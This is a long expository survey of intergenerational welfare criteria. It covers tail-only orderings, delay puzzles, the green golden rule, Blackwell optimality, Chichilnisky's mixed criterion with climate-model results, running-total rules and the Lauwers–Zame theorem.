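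The project has this structure if technical progress makes later starts slightly better. Suppose that a start by generation n gives every later generation 2.01 − 0.01/n, which is 2 for generation 1 and 2.005 for generation 2. Waiting for generation 2 lowers the running total by 1, but the extra 0.005 makes up for this after another 200 generations. The loss from each further delay is also eventually made up. Waiting is therefore always better under both the long-run average and the catching-up criterion, so neither gives a best date. With a discount factor of 0.99, an immediate start is better.

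Ranking by running totals can favour a series of choices that a tail-only ordering merely permits. In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, a man in Purgatory can earn two extra days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell, and he gets the same offer at the end of each day in Hell. If Heaven is worth 1 a day, Hell −1 and Purgatory 0, every deal adds 1 to his total, but if he accepts them all he never leaves Hell. A tail-only ordering ranks all finite numbers of deals equally, because each of them ends with Purgatory for ever. Discounting each day by a factor of 0.99 makes it best to stop after 20 deals.

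### Binding plans and rules against delay

One proposed solution is to choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle they call Satan's apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can take as many as she likes, but she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking one more gives her more apple and never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. If she follows this reasoning for every piece, she takes them all and loses the Garden.

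If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking a million pieces and no more. If she cannot, and her present choice has no influence on her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They attribute the disaster to her inability to bind herself. To make the conclusion easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers, each responsible for one piece and unable to influence the other advisers. Successive generations are in a similar position, although they can influence their successors to some extent.

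Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*, arguing that a counterintuitive result can count against a decision theory even if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In his version of the case, the pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and losing the Garden costs 10, so standard decision theory leads Eve to −9 when she could have had nearly 1. If he is right, supporters of a tail-only ordering cannot excuse endless delay by pointing out that no generation can bind its successors. Otherwise the excuse would have some force, since later generations can repeal any law or constitution.

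The power to bind later generations would not help a tail-only planner much. A first generation that could commit all the others would rule out never starting the project, but it would have no reason to prefer starting immediately to having the trillionth generation start it. A rule that lets at most k generations wait has the same limitation, because the ordering gives no reason to set k at zero rather than a trillion. Vallentyne thinks the solution to his own puzzle is probably to judge rules or strategies instead of single acts. The strategy of never producing anything is then impermissible, and every strategy that reaches a satisfactory level is permissible. Applied to the project, with the long-run average as the standard, this approach excludes only the plan of never starting.

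Requiring all generations to follow the same rule, as Rawls did for saving, looks more promising. If the rule must be either "start" or "wait", the project begins at once or never, and a tail-only ordering with uniform Pareto ranks starting at once above never starting. But a rule can also use chance. If each generation starts the project with a probability of one in a million, the project will eventually start with probability one, after an average wait of about a million generations. The long-run average is then 2, the same as with an immediate start. To choose between these two rules, the planner has to count what happens during the wait.

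### The green golden rule

The same gap appears in the economics of renewable resources. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule*, a working paper later published as *The Green Golden Rule* (1995), consider people who value both their consumption C and the stock A of an environmental good such as a forest. The stock changes at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=R(A)-aC,$$

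where R(A) is natural regrowth and a is the amount of the stock that each unit of consumption uses up. To find the highest possible long-run floor, they look for the best combination that people could maintain for ever. Regrowth must then equal use, so the problem is to maximise utility U(C, A) subject to R(A) = aC. Substituting C = R(A)/a and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{U_A}{U_C}=-\frac{R'(A)}{a}.$$

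The left side is the amount of consumption people would give up for another unit of forest, and the right side is the amount of sustainable consumption they have to give up for it. This condition is the green golden rule, named after the golden rule of growth theory, which identifies the highest consumption an economy can maintain for ever. If people value a larger forest, R′(A) must be negative at the best point, so the stock is larger than the one that regrows fastest.

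One of their examples uses the utility function ln C + γ ln A, with a = 1 and regrowth of rA(1 − A/K), where K is the largest stock that nature can support. The best stock is then K(1 + γ)/(2 + γ). If γ is 1, r is 0.1 a year and K is 90, the best stock is 60 and people can consume 2 a year.

Suppose that the stock is only 30. Regrowth is also 2 a year at that level, so people could consume 2 a year for ever and never let the forest recover. To reach 60, they have to consume less for a while. Recovery takes about 28 years if they consume half of the regrowth, and about 1,400 years if they consume 99 per cent of it. They could also keep the stock at 30 for a million years before starting the recovery. All three recovery paths lead to the green golden rule, so a tail-only ordering ranks them equally.

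Beltratti and colleagues acknowledge that the rule defines a long-run configuration but not a path to it. Their model also includes produced capital, but the rule ignores how much the economy starts with, because the economy can accumulate any amount given enough time. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal later call the lack of guidance about the path a weakness in *Sustainable Use of Renewable Resources* (1998), since some paths accumulate far more utility than others.

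The undiscounted total measures these differences. With consumption at 2, annual utility is ln 60 at the smaller stock and ln 120 at the larger one, so each year of delay lowers the total by ln 2, or about 0.69. From about the 37th year on, recovery on half the regrowth has a higher running total than staying at 30.

Some other criteria do select a path, but it leads to a different long-run stock. Under the infimum rule, the best plan is to stay at 30 for ever, because any recovery would make the first generation worse off. Beltratti and colleagues show that, under this rule, staying at the initial stock is best whenever that stock is below the green golden rule. Discounting at 3 per cent a year leads to a stock of 51, and the long-run stock approaches 60 as the discount rate falls to zero. Under Chichilnisky's mixed criterion with a constant discount rate, no best plan exists, because postponing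 the move to the green golden rule is always an improvement.

Delay can also be dangerous, so even a tail-only planner has a reason to act. Beltratti and colleagues point out that stocks below the fastest-growing level are ecologically unstable when people take a fixed amount each year. If a fire reduces the stock from 30 to 29, regrowth falls below 2, and consuming 2 a year would eventually destroy the forest, whereas a forest reduced from 60 to 59 would recover. If every year at 30 adds to the risk of permanent collapse, a tail-only ordering favours the fastest recovery, which means almost no consumption for 14 years. It would do so even if this reduced the risk only slightly, because it puts no limit on how much people give up during the recovery.

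### Choosing among policies with the same average

Researchers who study Markov decision processes have developed criteria for choosing among such paths. In these models, a planner repeatedly observes the state of a system and chooses an action, which determines a reward and the probabilities of the next state. The basic undiscounted criterion is a policy's *gain*, the long-run average of its expected rewards. Many policies tie on gain, and *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) calls the criterion "often too asymptotic".

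The first refinement compares the *bias* of policies that have the highest gain. The bias adds up the differences between each period's expected reward and the gain g:

$$b=\lim_{T\to\infty}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-g).$$

If the sums keep oscillating, one takes their long-run average instead. In the project example, every starting date has a gain of 2. If generation n starts the project, there are n − 1 shortfalls of 1 and one shortfall of 2, so the bias is −(n + 1). Starting immediately gives the highest possible bias, −2. Ramsey had used the same idea in 1928, when he looked for the savings plan that minimised the total shortfall from bliss, his term for the highest attainable level of enjoyment.

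Under a stricter refinement, due to the statistician David Blackwell, a policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor above some threshold below one. Starting immediately is Blackwell optimal, with a threshold of ½. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) gives an example in which all policies that always take the same action in the same state have the same gain, −1. Discounting selects the best of them only if the discount factor is above 10/11.

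Arthur Veinott connected these criteria in 1969, as *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recounts. Let $V_\delta(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of expected rewards under policy π, without the normalising factor. A policy π* is d-sensitive optimal if, for every alternative π and every starting state,

$$\liminf_{\delta\to1}\,\frac{V_\delta(\pi^*)-V_\delta(\pi)}{(1-\delta)^{d}}\;\ge\;0 .$$

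With d = −1, this selects the policies with the highest gain, and with d = 0, it selects those that also have the highest bias. Raising d further makes the test stricter, and a policy that passes for every d is Blackwell optimal.

Anyone who wants to treat generations equally should rank futures by gain and then by bias, without going on to Blackwell's criterion. Swapping the welfare of two generations changes neither the gain nor the bias, but Blackwell's criterion, like discounting, favours the order in which the higher welfare comes first, so it violates finite anonymity.

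Blackwell optimal policies always exist when the numbers of states and actions are finite, but they may not exist otherwise. In the forest example, each positive discount rate has a best path that settles at a different stock below 60, so no single path is best for all sufficiently low rates. Even in finite models, the threshold for the discount factor δ can be extremely close to one. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which 1/(1 − δ) at the threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3) for n states, or about a million for 60 states. It adds that no known algorithm finds Blackwell optimal policies in polynomial time.

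Like any tie-breaker, these refinements matter only when the gains are exactly equal. In an example from Boone and Tuynman, one policy has a gain of 2 and an immediate reward of 3, while another has a gain of 2 + θ and an immediate reward of 0. The first is better if θ is zero, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. No statistical test can establish that θ is exactly zero, so their learning algorithm treats nearly equal policies as tied and reduces the tolerance as data accumulate. The probability that it recommends a wrong policy goes to zero, but in cases like this one it can never certify that its current recommendation is right. A planner who must decide now whether to restore a forest cannot wait for the estimates to converge.

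## Giving both the present and the distant future a say

With a tie-breaker, early welfare matters only when two streams have exactly the same long-run value. Chichilnisky's criterion adds early and long-run welfare together instead, so a large early loss can outweigh a small long-run gain. In its general form, the value of a stream is

$$W(u)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\lambda_t u_t+\phi(u),$$

where the weights $\lambda_t$ are all positive and have a finite total, and φ(u) depends only on the tail. A simple version combines the discounted value with the limit:

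$$W(u)=(1-\beta)\,(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t-1}u_t+\beta\lim_{t\to\infty}u_t .$$

Here β, which lies strictly between 0 and 1, is the weight on the long run. If β is ½ and δ is 0.99, a stream's score is halfway between its discounted value and its limit:

| Stream | Discounted value | Limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ten zeros, then ones | 0.904 | 1 | 0.952 |
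| 1,000 zeros, then ones | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.50002 |

Raising everyone's welfare from 0.9 to 1 for ever can therefore justify at most 22 generations at 0. Discounting alone would allow at most ten, and a tail-only ordering that satisfies uniform Pareto would allow any finite number.

This partly answers the objections about neglect and sacrifice. Curing the disease that keeps a thousand generations at 0 raises the score from about 0.5 to 1. The policy that ruins a thousand generations to give everyone later an extra 0.001 lowers the score by about 0.5.

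### The axioms and the theorem

In *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), Chichilnisky defines a "sustainable preference" as a complete ordering, represented by a numerical function, that satisfies strong Pareto and is neither a dictatorship of the present nor of the future. Her first theorem shows that such orderings exist and that none of the usual criteria meets the definition. For example, the overtaking criterion is incomplete and the infimum rule violates strong Pareto.

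Her second theorem adds continuity and an independence condition, which requires that the rate at which one generation's welfare can replace another's not depend on how well off the generations are. The ordering can then be represented by a linear function, which must be a weighted sum of the generations' welfare plus a tail term.

We can derive the two parts of W as follows. Let $\lambda_t$ be the value of a stream with 1 at date t and 0 everywhere else. Strong Pareto implies that every $\lambda_t$ is positive. The first T weights add up to the value of a stream of T ones followed by zeros, which cannot exceed the value of a constant stream of ones, so the sum of all the weights is finite. Let φ(u) be W(u) minus the weighted sum $\sum_t \lambda_t u_t$. Then φ is zero for any stream with only finitely many non-zero terms, so by linearity it is the same for any two streams that differ in finitely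 many periods.

Each part prevents one of the dictatorships. Without φ, only the weighted sum would remain, and for every strict preference there would be a date after which generations could not reverse it. With φ in the simple version, (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) scores 0.005 more than (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), but changing the second stream to ones after any date K adds at least 0.5 to its score and reverses the ranking. Without the weighted sum, the ordering would be tail-only.

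The ban on a dictatorship of the future is redundant because strong Pareto already excludes orderings that depend only on the long run. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky (1999) note in *Intergenerational Choice* that this follows immediately. The ban on a dictatorship of the present is needed to rule out discounted utilitarianism, which satisfies all the other conditions.

Chichilnisky's criterion does not treat individual generations equally, although she describes it as a more symmetric treatment of generations. It violates finite anonymity because infinitely many positive weights can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. The linear tail term also cannot be constructed explicitly if it has to cover every bounded stream. Using the long-run floor as the tail term avoids this problem but gives up linearity.

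### Koopmans's theorem and inconsistent plans

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates, including continuity, sensitivity and stationarity, imply impatience for broad classes of consumption plans. Adding a further separability condition leads to discounted utilitarianism. His sensitivity postulate requires only that a change in the first period alone sometimes affect the ranking. This is much weaker than strong Pareto, but it still excludes every tail-only ordering.

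Chichilnisky's criterion satisfies the same sensitivity postulate and is continuous in the sup norm, but it violates stationarity. Putting the same extra generation in front of two streams shrinks the difference between their discounted values by the factor δ but leaves the difference between their limits unchanged. If the two differences have opposite signs, adding enough common generations can reverse the ranking.

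As a result, later generations may abandon plans that seemed best at the start. Consider a project that would reduce 50 generations from 0.9 to 0 and then raise everyone to 1. With β at ½ and δ at 0.99, starting the project now scores 0.80, so a constant 0.9 is better. But the first generation would favour starting it 108 or more generations later, because the limit is the same and the discounted loss is much smaller, so it would plan for generation 109 to begin. When generation 109 applies the same criterion to its own future, it faces the same choice as generation 1 and also decides not to start.

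Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, connect this inconsistency with a more general result. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed that any efficient way of combining people's different discount rates leads to inconsistent plans unless one person's preferences decide everything. Chichilnisky's criterion is in effect a compromise between a planner who discounts and one who does not.

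### Generations in the middle

Asheim points out in *Sustainable Intergenerational Preferences* that one ban on dictatorship protects the present and the other protects the infinite future, but neither protects generations in the finite future.

For example, take a stream with 500 generations at 1, a million at 0, and 1 for ever after. With β at ½ and δ at 0.99, its discounted value is 0.993 and its limit is 1, so it scores 0.997 and ranks above a constant 0.99. It would still do so if the misery lasted for a trillion generations. Other weights have the same problem. Because their total is finite, the sum of the weights after a given date shrinks towards zero as that date gets later, so a catastrophe of any finite length barely lowers the score if it comes late enough.

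Asheim prefers sustainable discounted utilitarianism, which he developed with Tapan Mitra. It works like discounting when the present generation is worse off than the future, but gives the present generation no weight when it is better off. In the example, the million generations at 0 reduce the value of the stream from generation 501 onward to almost zero. The 500 earlier generations are better off than that, so their welfare doesn't count, and the whole stream also has a value close to zero. The criterion therefore ranks the constant stream of 0.99 higher. It violates strong Pareto, because a gain to a generation that is already better off than its successors makes no difference.

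*A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long, 2009) replaces the tail term with the welfare of the worst-off generation, partly because many economic models have no best plan under Chichilnisky's criterion. With equal weights on the two parts, the stream with a million zeros scores about 0.5. But the worst-off generation's welfare would be 0 even if only one generation suffered, so this part does not distinguish a short catastrophe from a long one.

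The tail term can also ignore some of the people in the distant future. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky give an example in which the term depends only on the even-numbered generations. They suggest reading the odd numbers as years in a world that a meteorite hit, and the even numbers as years in a world that it missed. The criterion satisfies both bans on dictatorship but ignores the long-run welfare of everyone who lives after the impact.

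No linear criterion of this kind can give every infinite group of generations some weight in the tail. To prove this, Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky label the generations with the fractions between 0 and 1 and choose, for each real number in that range, a sequence of fractions that converges to it. Any two of these sequences share only finitely many fractions, so their tails do not overlap. There are uncountably many sequences, but only countably many non-overlapping groups can have positive weight if the total is finite. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky therefore consider only groups that share a common history. Possible histories form a branching tree, and the planner divides the tail weight at each fork so that every branch gets some.

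### Why there may be no best plan

Suppose everyone has 0.5, and one generation can fall to 0 to raise all later ones to 0.504. With δ at 0.99, the project lowers the discounted value slightly, and by less the later it starts, but it always adds 0.004 to the limit. With β at ½, starting immediately scores 0.50148 and starting at generation 100 scores 0.50181. The score approaches 0.502 as the start is delayed further, but never starting scores only 0.5, so no plan is best.

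Asheim and Ekeland prove that the same thing happens in Ramsey's growth model, where people divide output between consumption and adding to a stock of capital or a natural resource. The discounted optimum leads to a particular stock, and a larger one would support higher consumption for ever. The proof shows that every plan can be improved:

1. If consumption approaches the level that the discounted optimum leads to, people can follow that optimum for a very long time and then build up a larger stock. The discounted loss is tiny and the long-run gain is not.
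2. If consumption does not approach that level, people can follow the discounted optimum for longer before switching to a path with the same long-run value. This raises the discounted value and leaves the tail term unchanged.

The argument depends on being able to reach the same long-run outcome after any delay, which is not possible with a resource that cannot regrow. Chichilnisky reports Geoffrey Heal's result that, when people value the remaining stock as well as what they consume, an optimal plan preserves part of the stock for ever. The amount preserved depends on the weight given to the long run.

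#### Discount rates that fall over time

For renewable resources, Chichilnisky's remedy is a discount rate that falls towards zero. Her theorem, which Heal proved, states that a best path exists if and only if the rate falls in this way. That path then approaches the green golden rule. Plans that weight every generation equally up to a finite horizon also stay near the green golden rule for more of their time as the horizon lengthens.

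Falling rates work because the weighted sum itself eventually ranks the long-run improvement higher. In the example above, suppose the weight of generation t is proportional to 1/t². The generations after t then have about t times as much combined weight as generation t alone. Waiting is an improvement at first, but eventually the later generations have so much relative weight that further delay lowers the weighted sum. The best plan is for generation 251 to start.

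Later generations may still change the plan. If generation 251 reassigns the weights, counting itself as generation 1, it will want to wait another 250 generations. The plan is consistent only if every generation keeps the weights generation 1 assigned to each date, and later generations have no obvious reason to do so.

Chichilnisky also defends falling rates on empirical grounds. In the experiments she cites, people discount at 15 per cent or more over periods of up to five years, about 10 per cent over ten years, 5 per cent over thirty to fifty years and 2 per cent over a hundred. She compares this with the Weber–Fechner law, by which the louder a sound already is, the less people respond to a given change in it. If the discount rate is k/t at a distance of t years, the weights are proportional to $t^{-k}$. These weights have a finite total only if k is greater than one, although she says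 they have one for every positive k. The evidence, which she calls tentative, makes falling rates more realistic as a description of people's choices, but it does not show that those choices are fair to later generations.

#### A game between generations

Asheim and Ekeland give up the search for a best plan and ask what successive generations would do if each applied Chichilnisky's criterion and took its successors' behaviour as given. If the initial stock is below the level that discounting leads to, generations follow the discounted path and the weight on the long run has no effect. If it is above that level, they may preserve more than they would under discounting.

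Suppose later generations would preserve a forest as long as it covered at least 60 square kilometres, but would cut it down to 50 once it fell below 60. A generation that inherits exactly 60 and cuts slightly more than regrows would then cause a permanent loss, which the tail term counts in full. The threat of this loss can make preservation stable. A generation that inherits 55 has no such incentive, because a little restraint would not stop its successors from cutting the forest down to 50.

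Many different thresholds can be stable in this way. To single out one outcome, Asheim and Ekeland assume that each generation coordinates on an almost best equilibrium and expects later ones to do the same. They find the result attractive because people help later generations who would otherwise be worse off, but have no unlimited duty to those who will be better off. But this protection depends on what people expect their successors to do. If everyone expects the forest to shrink to 50 whatever they do, the tail term gives them no reason to preserve it.

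### Choosing the weight on the long run

Chichilnisky's axioms require β to be positive and below one, but they do not say where in that range it should be. With δ at 0.99, the examples used so far give different limits:

| Result | Values of β |
|---|---|
| Preserving the forest ranks above destroying it | above about 0.17 |
| A thousand zeros, then ones, rank above a constant 0.9 | above about 0.9 |
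| Ruining a thousand generations for a lasting gain of 0.001 ranks as an improvement | above about 0.999 |

Any β between 0.2 and 0.85 therefore favors preserving the forest and rules out both thousand-generation sacrifices. These cases do not require a precise weight, but others do. Raising everyone later from 0.9 to 1 justifies up to 22 generations at 0 when β = ½, and up to 68 when β = 0.8.

The weight matters a great deal in a climate model that Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017), in *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, used to test the criterion. The model, William Nordhaus's DICE, links economic growth to emissions, warming and damage. Since it has a finite horizon, they replaced the tail term with welfare in the final period, around 2200. The results with Nordhaus's damage estimates were:

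| Criterion | Emissions cut in 2015 | Emissions cut in 2105 | Warming in 2195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 1.5 per cent a year | 16% | 44% | 3.5 °C |
| No discounting | 25% | 67% | 2.4 °C |
| Mixed, weight of 10⁻⁹ on the discounted sum | 18% | 46% | 3.3 °C |
| Mixed, weight of 10⁻¹⁰ | 5% | 100% | 2.3 °C |
| Mixed, weight of 10⁻¹¹ | 100% | 100% | 0.9 °C |

Giving the final period a weight of 1/60 had no effect on policy. The results changed only when almost all the weight was on that period, and then they changed abruptly. Botzen and colleagues point out that whether a weight is small depends on how the model measures welfare. Chichilnisky has suggested setting the long-run weight by the marginal value of a resource at the point of extinction, which would make the weight very high. Botzen and colleagues find that her suggestion does not determine a specific number.

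The plan with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ also illustrates Asheim's criticism. It allows more emissions at first than ordinary discounting, and then cuts them completely around 2100. The discounted sum benefits early generations and the final term benefits the last one, while those in between get little consideration. Botzen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a reason to prefer undiscounted utilitarianism, which cuts emissions more smoothly and doesn't require a choice of weight.

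Lowering the discount rate can weaken climate policy under the mixed criterion. With a weight of 10⁻¹¹, cutting the rate from 1.5 to 0.1 per cent a year raises warming in 2105 from about 1 °C to 2 °C. The lower rate makes the discounted sum larger, so the final period has less influence.

These figures may be unreliable. When only the final period counts, the model's world output in 2195 is $322 trillion, against $815 trillion without discounting. Population and savings rates are the same in both runs, so people in the final period would apparently be much better off under the plan without discounting. That could not happen if the first plan maximised their welfare. Botzen and colleagues state that the software found a global optimum, but the output figures are evidence that it did not.

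They also report that Richard Tol tested the mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion in a climate model. It led to larger emission cuts than discounting did, but only under extreme assumptions, such as very high climate damage and a high probability that welfare would decline. If people keep getting richer, the worst-off generation is an early one, so concern for it is no reason to cut emissions.

### Different weights for distant gains and losses

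Chichilnisky's linear criterion gives distant gains and distant losses the same weight. Drugeon and Ha-Huy's *A Not so Myopic Axiomatization of Discounting* (2018) shows that we can separate the near and distant future without this assumption.

They measure the importance of the distant future with two numbers. The weight on distant gains, $\chi_g$, is the limit of the value of a stream of zeros followed by ones as the ones start later and later. The weight on distant losses, $\chi_\ell$, is one minus the limit of the value of a stream of ones followed by zeros as the zeros start later and later.

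The distant future can matter even when both weights are zero, as they are in one of Drugeon and Ha-Huy's examples. The rule in that example uses two discounted values, A and B. It takes the higher of B and the long-run floor, then the lower of that result and A. Suppose A uses a discount factor of 0.9 and B uses 0.99, and welfare is 1 for ten periods, then 0 for a very long time. Then A is about 0.65 and B about 0.10. If welfare eventually settles at 0.5, the stream's value is 0.5. If welfare stays at 0, the value is about 0.10. The tail matters here however late the change comes, because its effect depends on what happened earlier.

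Two axioms exclude such interactions. One requires that comparisons between a distant tail and a constant tail not depend on what comes before them, and the other requires that comparisons between early parts not depend on what comes after. Drugeon and Ha-Huy also assume completeness, a form of continuity, and that mixing two streams with the same constant stream preserves their ranking. Every stream then has a near-future value N(u) and a distant-future value D(u), and its overall value is

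$$I(u)=\begin{cases}(1-\chi_g)\,N(u)+\chi_g\,D(u) & \text{if } D(u)\ge N(u),\\[2pt](1-\chi_\ell)\,N(u)+\chi_\ell\,D(u) & \text{if } D(u)<N(u).\end{cases}$$

If the weights are equal, this is a fixed mixture like Chichilnisky's, although N and D need not be linear. Drugeon and Ha-Huy call a planner with a higher weight on distant losses pessimistic. Such a planner can protect the distant future while allowing smaller present sacrifices for distant gains than a planner who gives both gains and losses the higher weight. Suppose that $\chi_g$ is 0.1 and $\chi_\ell$ is 0.5, that N is the discounted value with δ at 0.99, and that D is the long-run floor. The plan that destroys the forest then scores 0.15, and preserving it scores 0.25. The planner would allow at most 11 generations at 0 to raise everyone later from 0.9 to 1. With a single weight of 0.5, the limit would be 22 generations. With a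 single weight of 0.1, the destructive plan would score 0.27 and rank above preservation.

The additional flexibility does not make the criterion easier to apply. Drugeon and Ha-Huy see little hope that it will guarantee that a best plan exists, and inconsistency over time remains a problem. They suggest studying the choices of successive generations as a game, as Asheim and Ekeland do, but expect this to be considerably harder when gains and losses have different weights.

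## Rankings that stay sensitive to individual generations

Chichilnisky's criterion gives every generation some weight, but it violates finite anonymity. Diamond's theorem implies that a complete ordering that satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto cannot be sup-norm continuous. Several explicit rules satisfy both axioms, but they are neither sup-norm continuous nor complete.

### Four rules based on running totals

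Write $D_T$ for the lead of stream u over stream v at date T:

$$D_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t-v_t).$$

Each of the following rules uses this lead, or a discounted version of it:

- **Basu–Mitra rule.** u is at least as good as v if, at some date T, the lead is zero or more and no later generation is worse off in u.
- **Overtaking.** u is better than v if the lead eventually stays above zero. The streams tie if it eventually stays at exactly zero.
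- **Catching-up.** u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of the lead is zero or more.
- **Limit of discounting.** u is at least as good as v if the discounted sum of the differences, without the normalising factor, has a lower limit of zero or more as δ approaches one.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra introduced the first rule in 2007, and Jonsson and Voorneveld proposed the last in 2018. The table shows which stream ranks higher under each rule. A dash means the rule does not compare the two.

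| First stream | Second stream | Basu–Mitra | Overtaking | Catching-up | Limit of discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0, 0, 0, 0, ... | first | first | first | first |
| 1, ¾, ⅝, 9/16, ... | 0, 1, ¾, ⅝, ... | – | first | first | first |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, ... | ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, ... | – | first | tie | tie |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 0, 1, 0, 1, ... | – | – | first | first |
| ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | – | – | – | tie |
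| Doubling stream | Constant ½ | – | – | – | – |

The second pair is a rescaled example from *Generalized time-invariant overtaking* (Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee, 2010). The second stream is the first delayed by a generation, with a 0 in front. The first stream has the higher running total at every date, by a margin that shrinks towards ½, and it has no generation at 0, so utilitarians and egalitarians should both prefer it. The Basu–Mitra rule cannot rank the pair, because every generation after the first is better off in the second stream.

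In the third pair, the first stream's lead is ½, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on. Overtaking ranks the first stream higher because its lead never disappears, while catching-up ranks the two equally because the lead shrinks to zero. Some authors define catching-up so that a shrinking lead still counts, and their version also ranks the first stream higher.

To see how the limit of discounting ranks the two pairs of alternating streams, we can rewrite the discounted sum as a weighted average of the leads:

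$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t-1}(u_t-v_t)=(1-\delta)\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}\delta^{T-1}D_T .$$

As δ approaches one, this approaches the long-run average of the lead, if that average exists. For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the lead alternates between 1 and 0 and averages ½. If the first stream starts with ½ instead of 1, the lead alternates between ½ and −½ and averages zero, so the streams tie. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, note that Veinott proposed a similar criterion in 1966, based on averages of running totals.

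Averaging can also turn a strict ranking into a tie. If u leads v by 1 at perfect-square dates and is level with it at all others, catching-up ranks u higher, but the average lead tends to zero. Averaging also does not help with the doubling stream, whose lead over a constant ½ is 1½ at date 7, −2½ at date 15, and keeps swinging more widely.

All four rules satisfy strong Pareto, so the complaint about neglect doesn't apply to them. Curing the disease that keeps a thousand generations at 0 is an improvement under each rule, even if the cure reaches only one generation. The complaint about sacrifice still applies, because a fixed gain to every later generation makes up for any early loss under all four rules.

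### Whether the order of generations may matter

Three of the rules (overtaking, catching-up and the limit of discounting) depend on the order in which we count the generations. In a rescaled version of another example from Asheim and colleagues, the running total of (¾, 0, ½, 0, ½, ...) exceeds that of (0, ½, 0, ½, 0, ...) by ¾ or ¼ at every date, and all three rules rank the first stream higher. If we move generation 2 to date 1, every other even-numbered generation two dates earlier and every odd-numbered generation two dates later, the streams become (0, 0, ¾, 0, ½, ...) and (½, ½, 0, ½, 0, ...). The first stream's running total is now lower at every date, and all three rules reverse their ranking, although every generation has the same welfare as before.

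The Basu–Mitra rule avoids the reversal because it does not rank the pair in either order. Leaving the pair unranked is appropriate if the positions stand for individual people, since people born in the same generation have no natural order. If the positions stand for dates, a planner has some reason to count from the present onwards, because any finite horizon reaches earlier dates before later ones.

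Even with dates, preferring (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) to (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) looks like a trace of impatience. We could make these streams tie by allowing rearrangements within successive blocks of equal length. Lauwers calls this fixed-step anonymity and showed that it is compatible with strong Pareto, but together they violate stationarity. If we put a 0 in front of both streams, they become (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, ...). The first ties with (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) by swapping neighbours, and (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is better than the second by strong Pareto, so adding the same first generation to both streams breaks their tie. The four rules in the table all satisfy stationarity, because a common first term does not affect the difference between the streams.

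### The Lauwers–Zame theorem

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no explicitly definable complete ordering satisfies both finite anonymity and an adequate Pareto axiom. Zame (2007) and Lauwers (2010) proved this, and economists now call the result the Lauwers–Zame theorem. In Lauwers's version, welfare can only be 0 or 1, and the Pareto axiom requires only that a stream be better if infinitely many generations gain and none loses.

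The Axiom of Choice implies that such orderings exist. One of them ranks u at least as high as v if the set of dates at which u's running total is at least v's belongs to a given free ultrafilter. But how it ranks (½, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) depends on whether the ultrafilter contains the set of odd dates or the set of even dates.

The theorem also implies that if an explicit, complete and finitely anonymous ordering never ranks a stream lower because some generations gain, it must sometimes ignore a single generation's gain. Suppose it counted every such gain as an improvement. Then it would also count every gain to infinitely many generations as an improvement, since we could raise one generation first, which improves the stream, and then the others, which doesn't make it worse. The theorem rules out such an ordering.

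Whether a weakened Pareto axiom escapes the theorem depends on the share of generations that gain. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, consider streams in which everyone gains during some very long blocks of time and nobody gains during others. If the blocks end at dates 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, the latest block covers nearly all the dates so far, so the share of generations that have gained can repeatedly rise close to 100 per cent and fall back close to zero. They prove that no explicit complete ordering with finite anonymity can count all such changes as improvements.

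The outcome is different if the axiom applies only when the share of generations that gain eventually stays above some positive level. Petri (2019) gave an explicit numerical rule that satisfies this weaker axiom and finite anonymity when the number of welfare levels is finite. Petri also showed that no numerical rule satisfies both when there are infinitely many levels. Dubey and colleagues left open whether an explicit ordering could satisfy both in the infinite case.

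### How much an order-free ranking can compare

No ranking, explicit or not, can be complete if it satisfies strong Pareto and never changes when we rearrange both streams in the same way. Jeremy Goodman and Harvey Lederman, in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, credit Askell with the proof.

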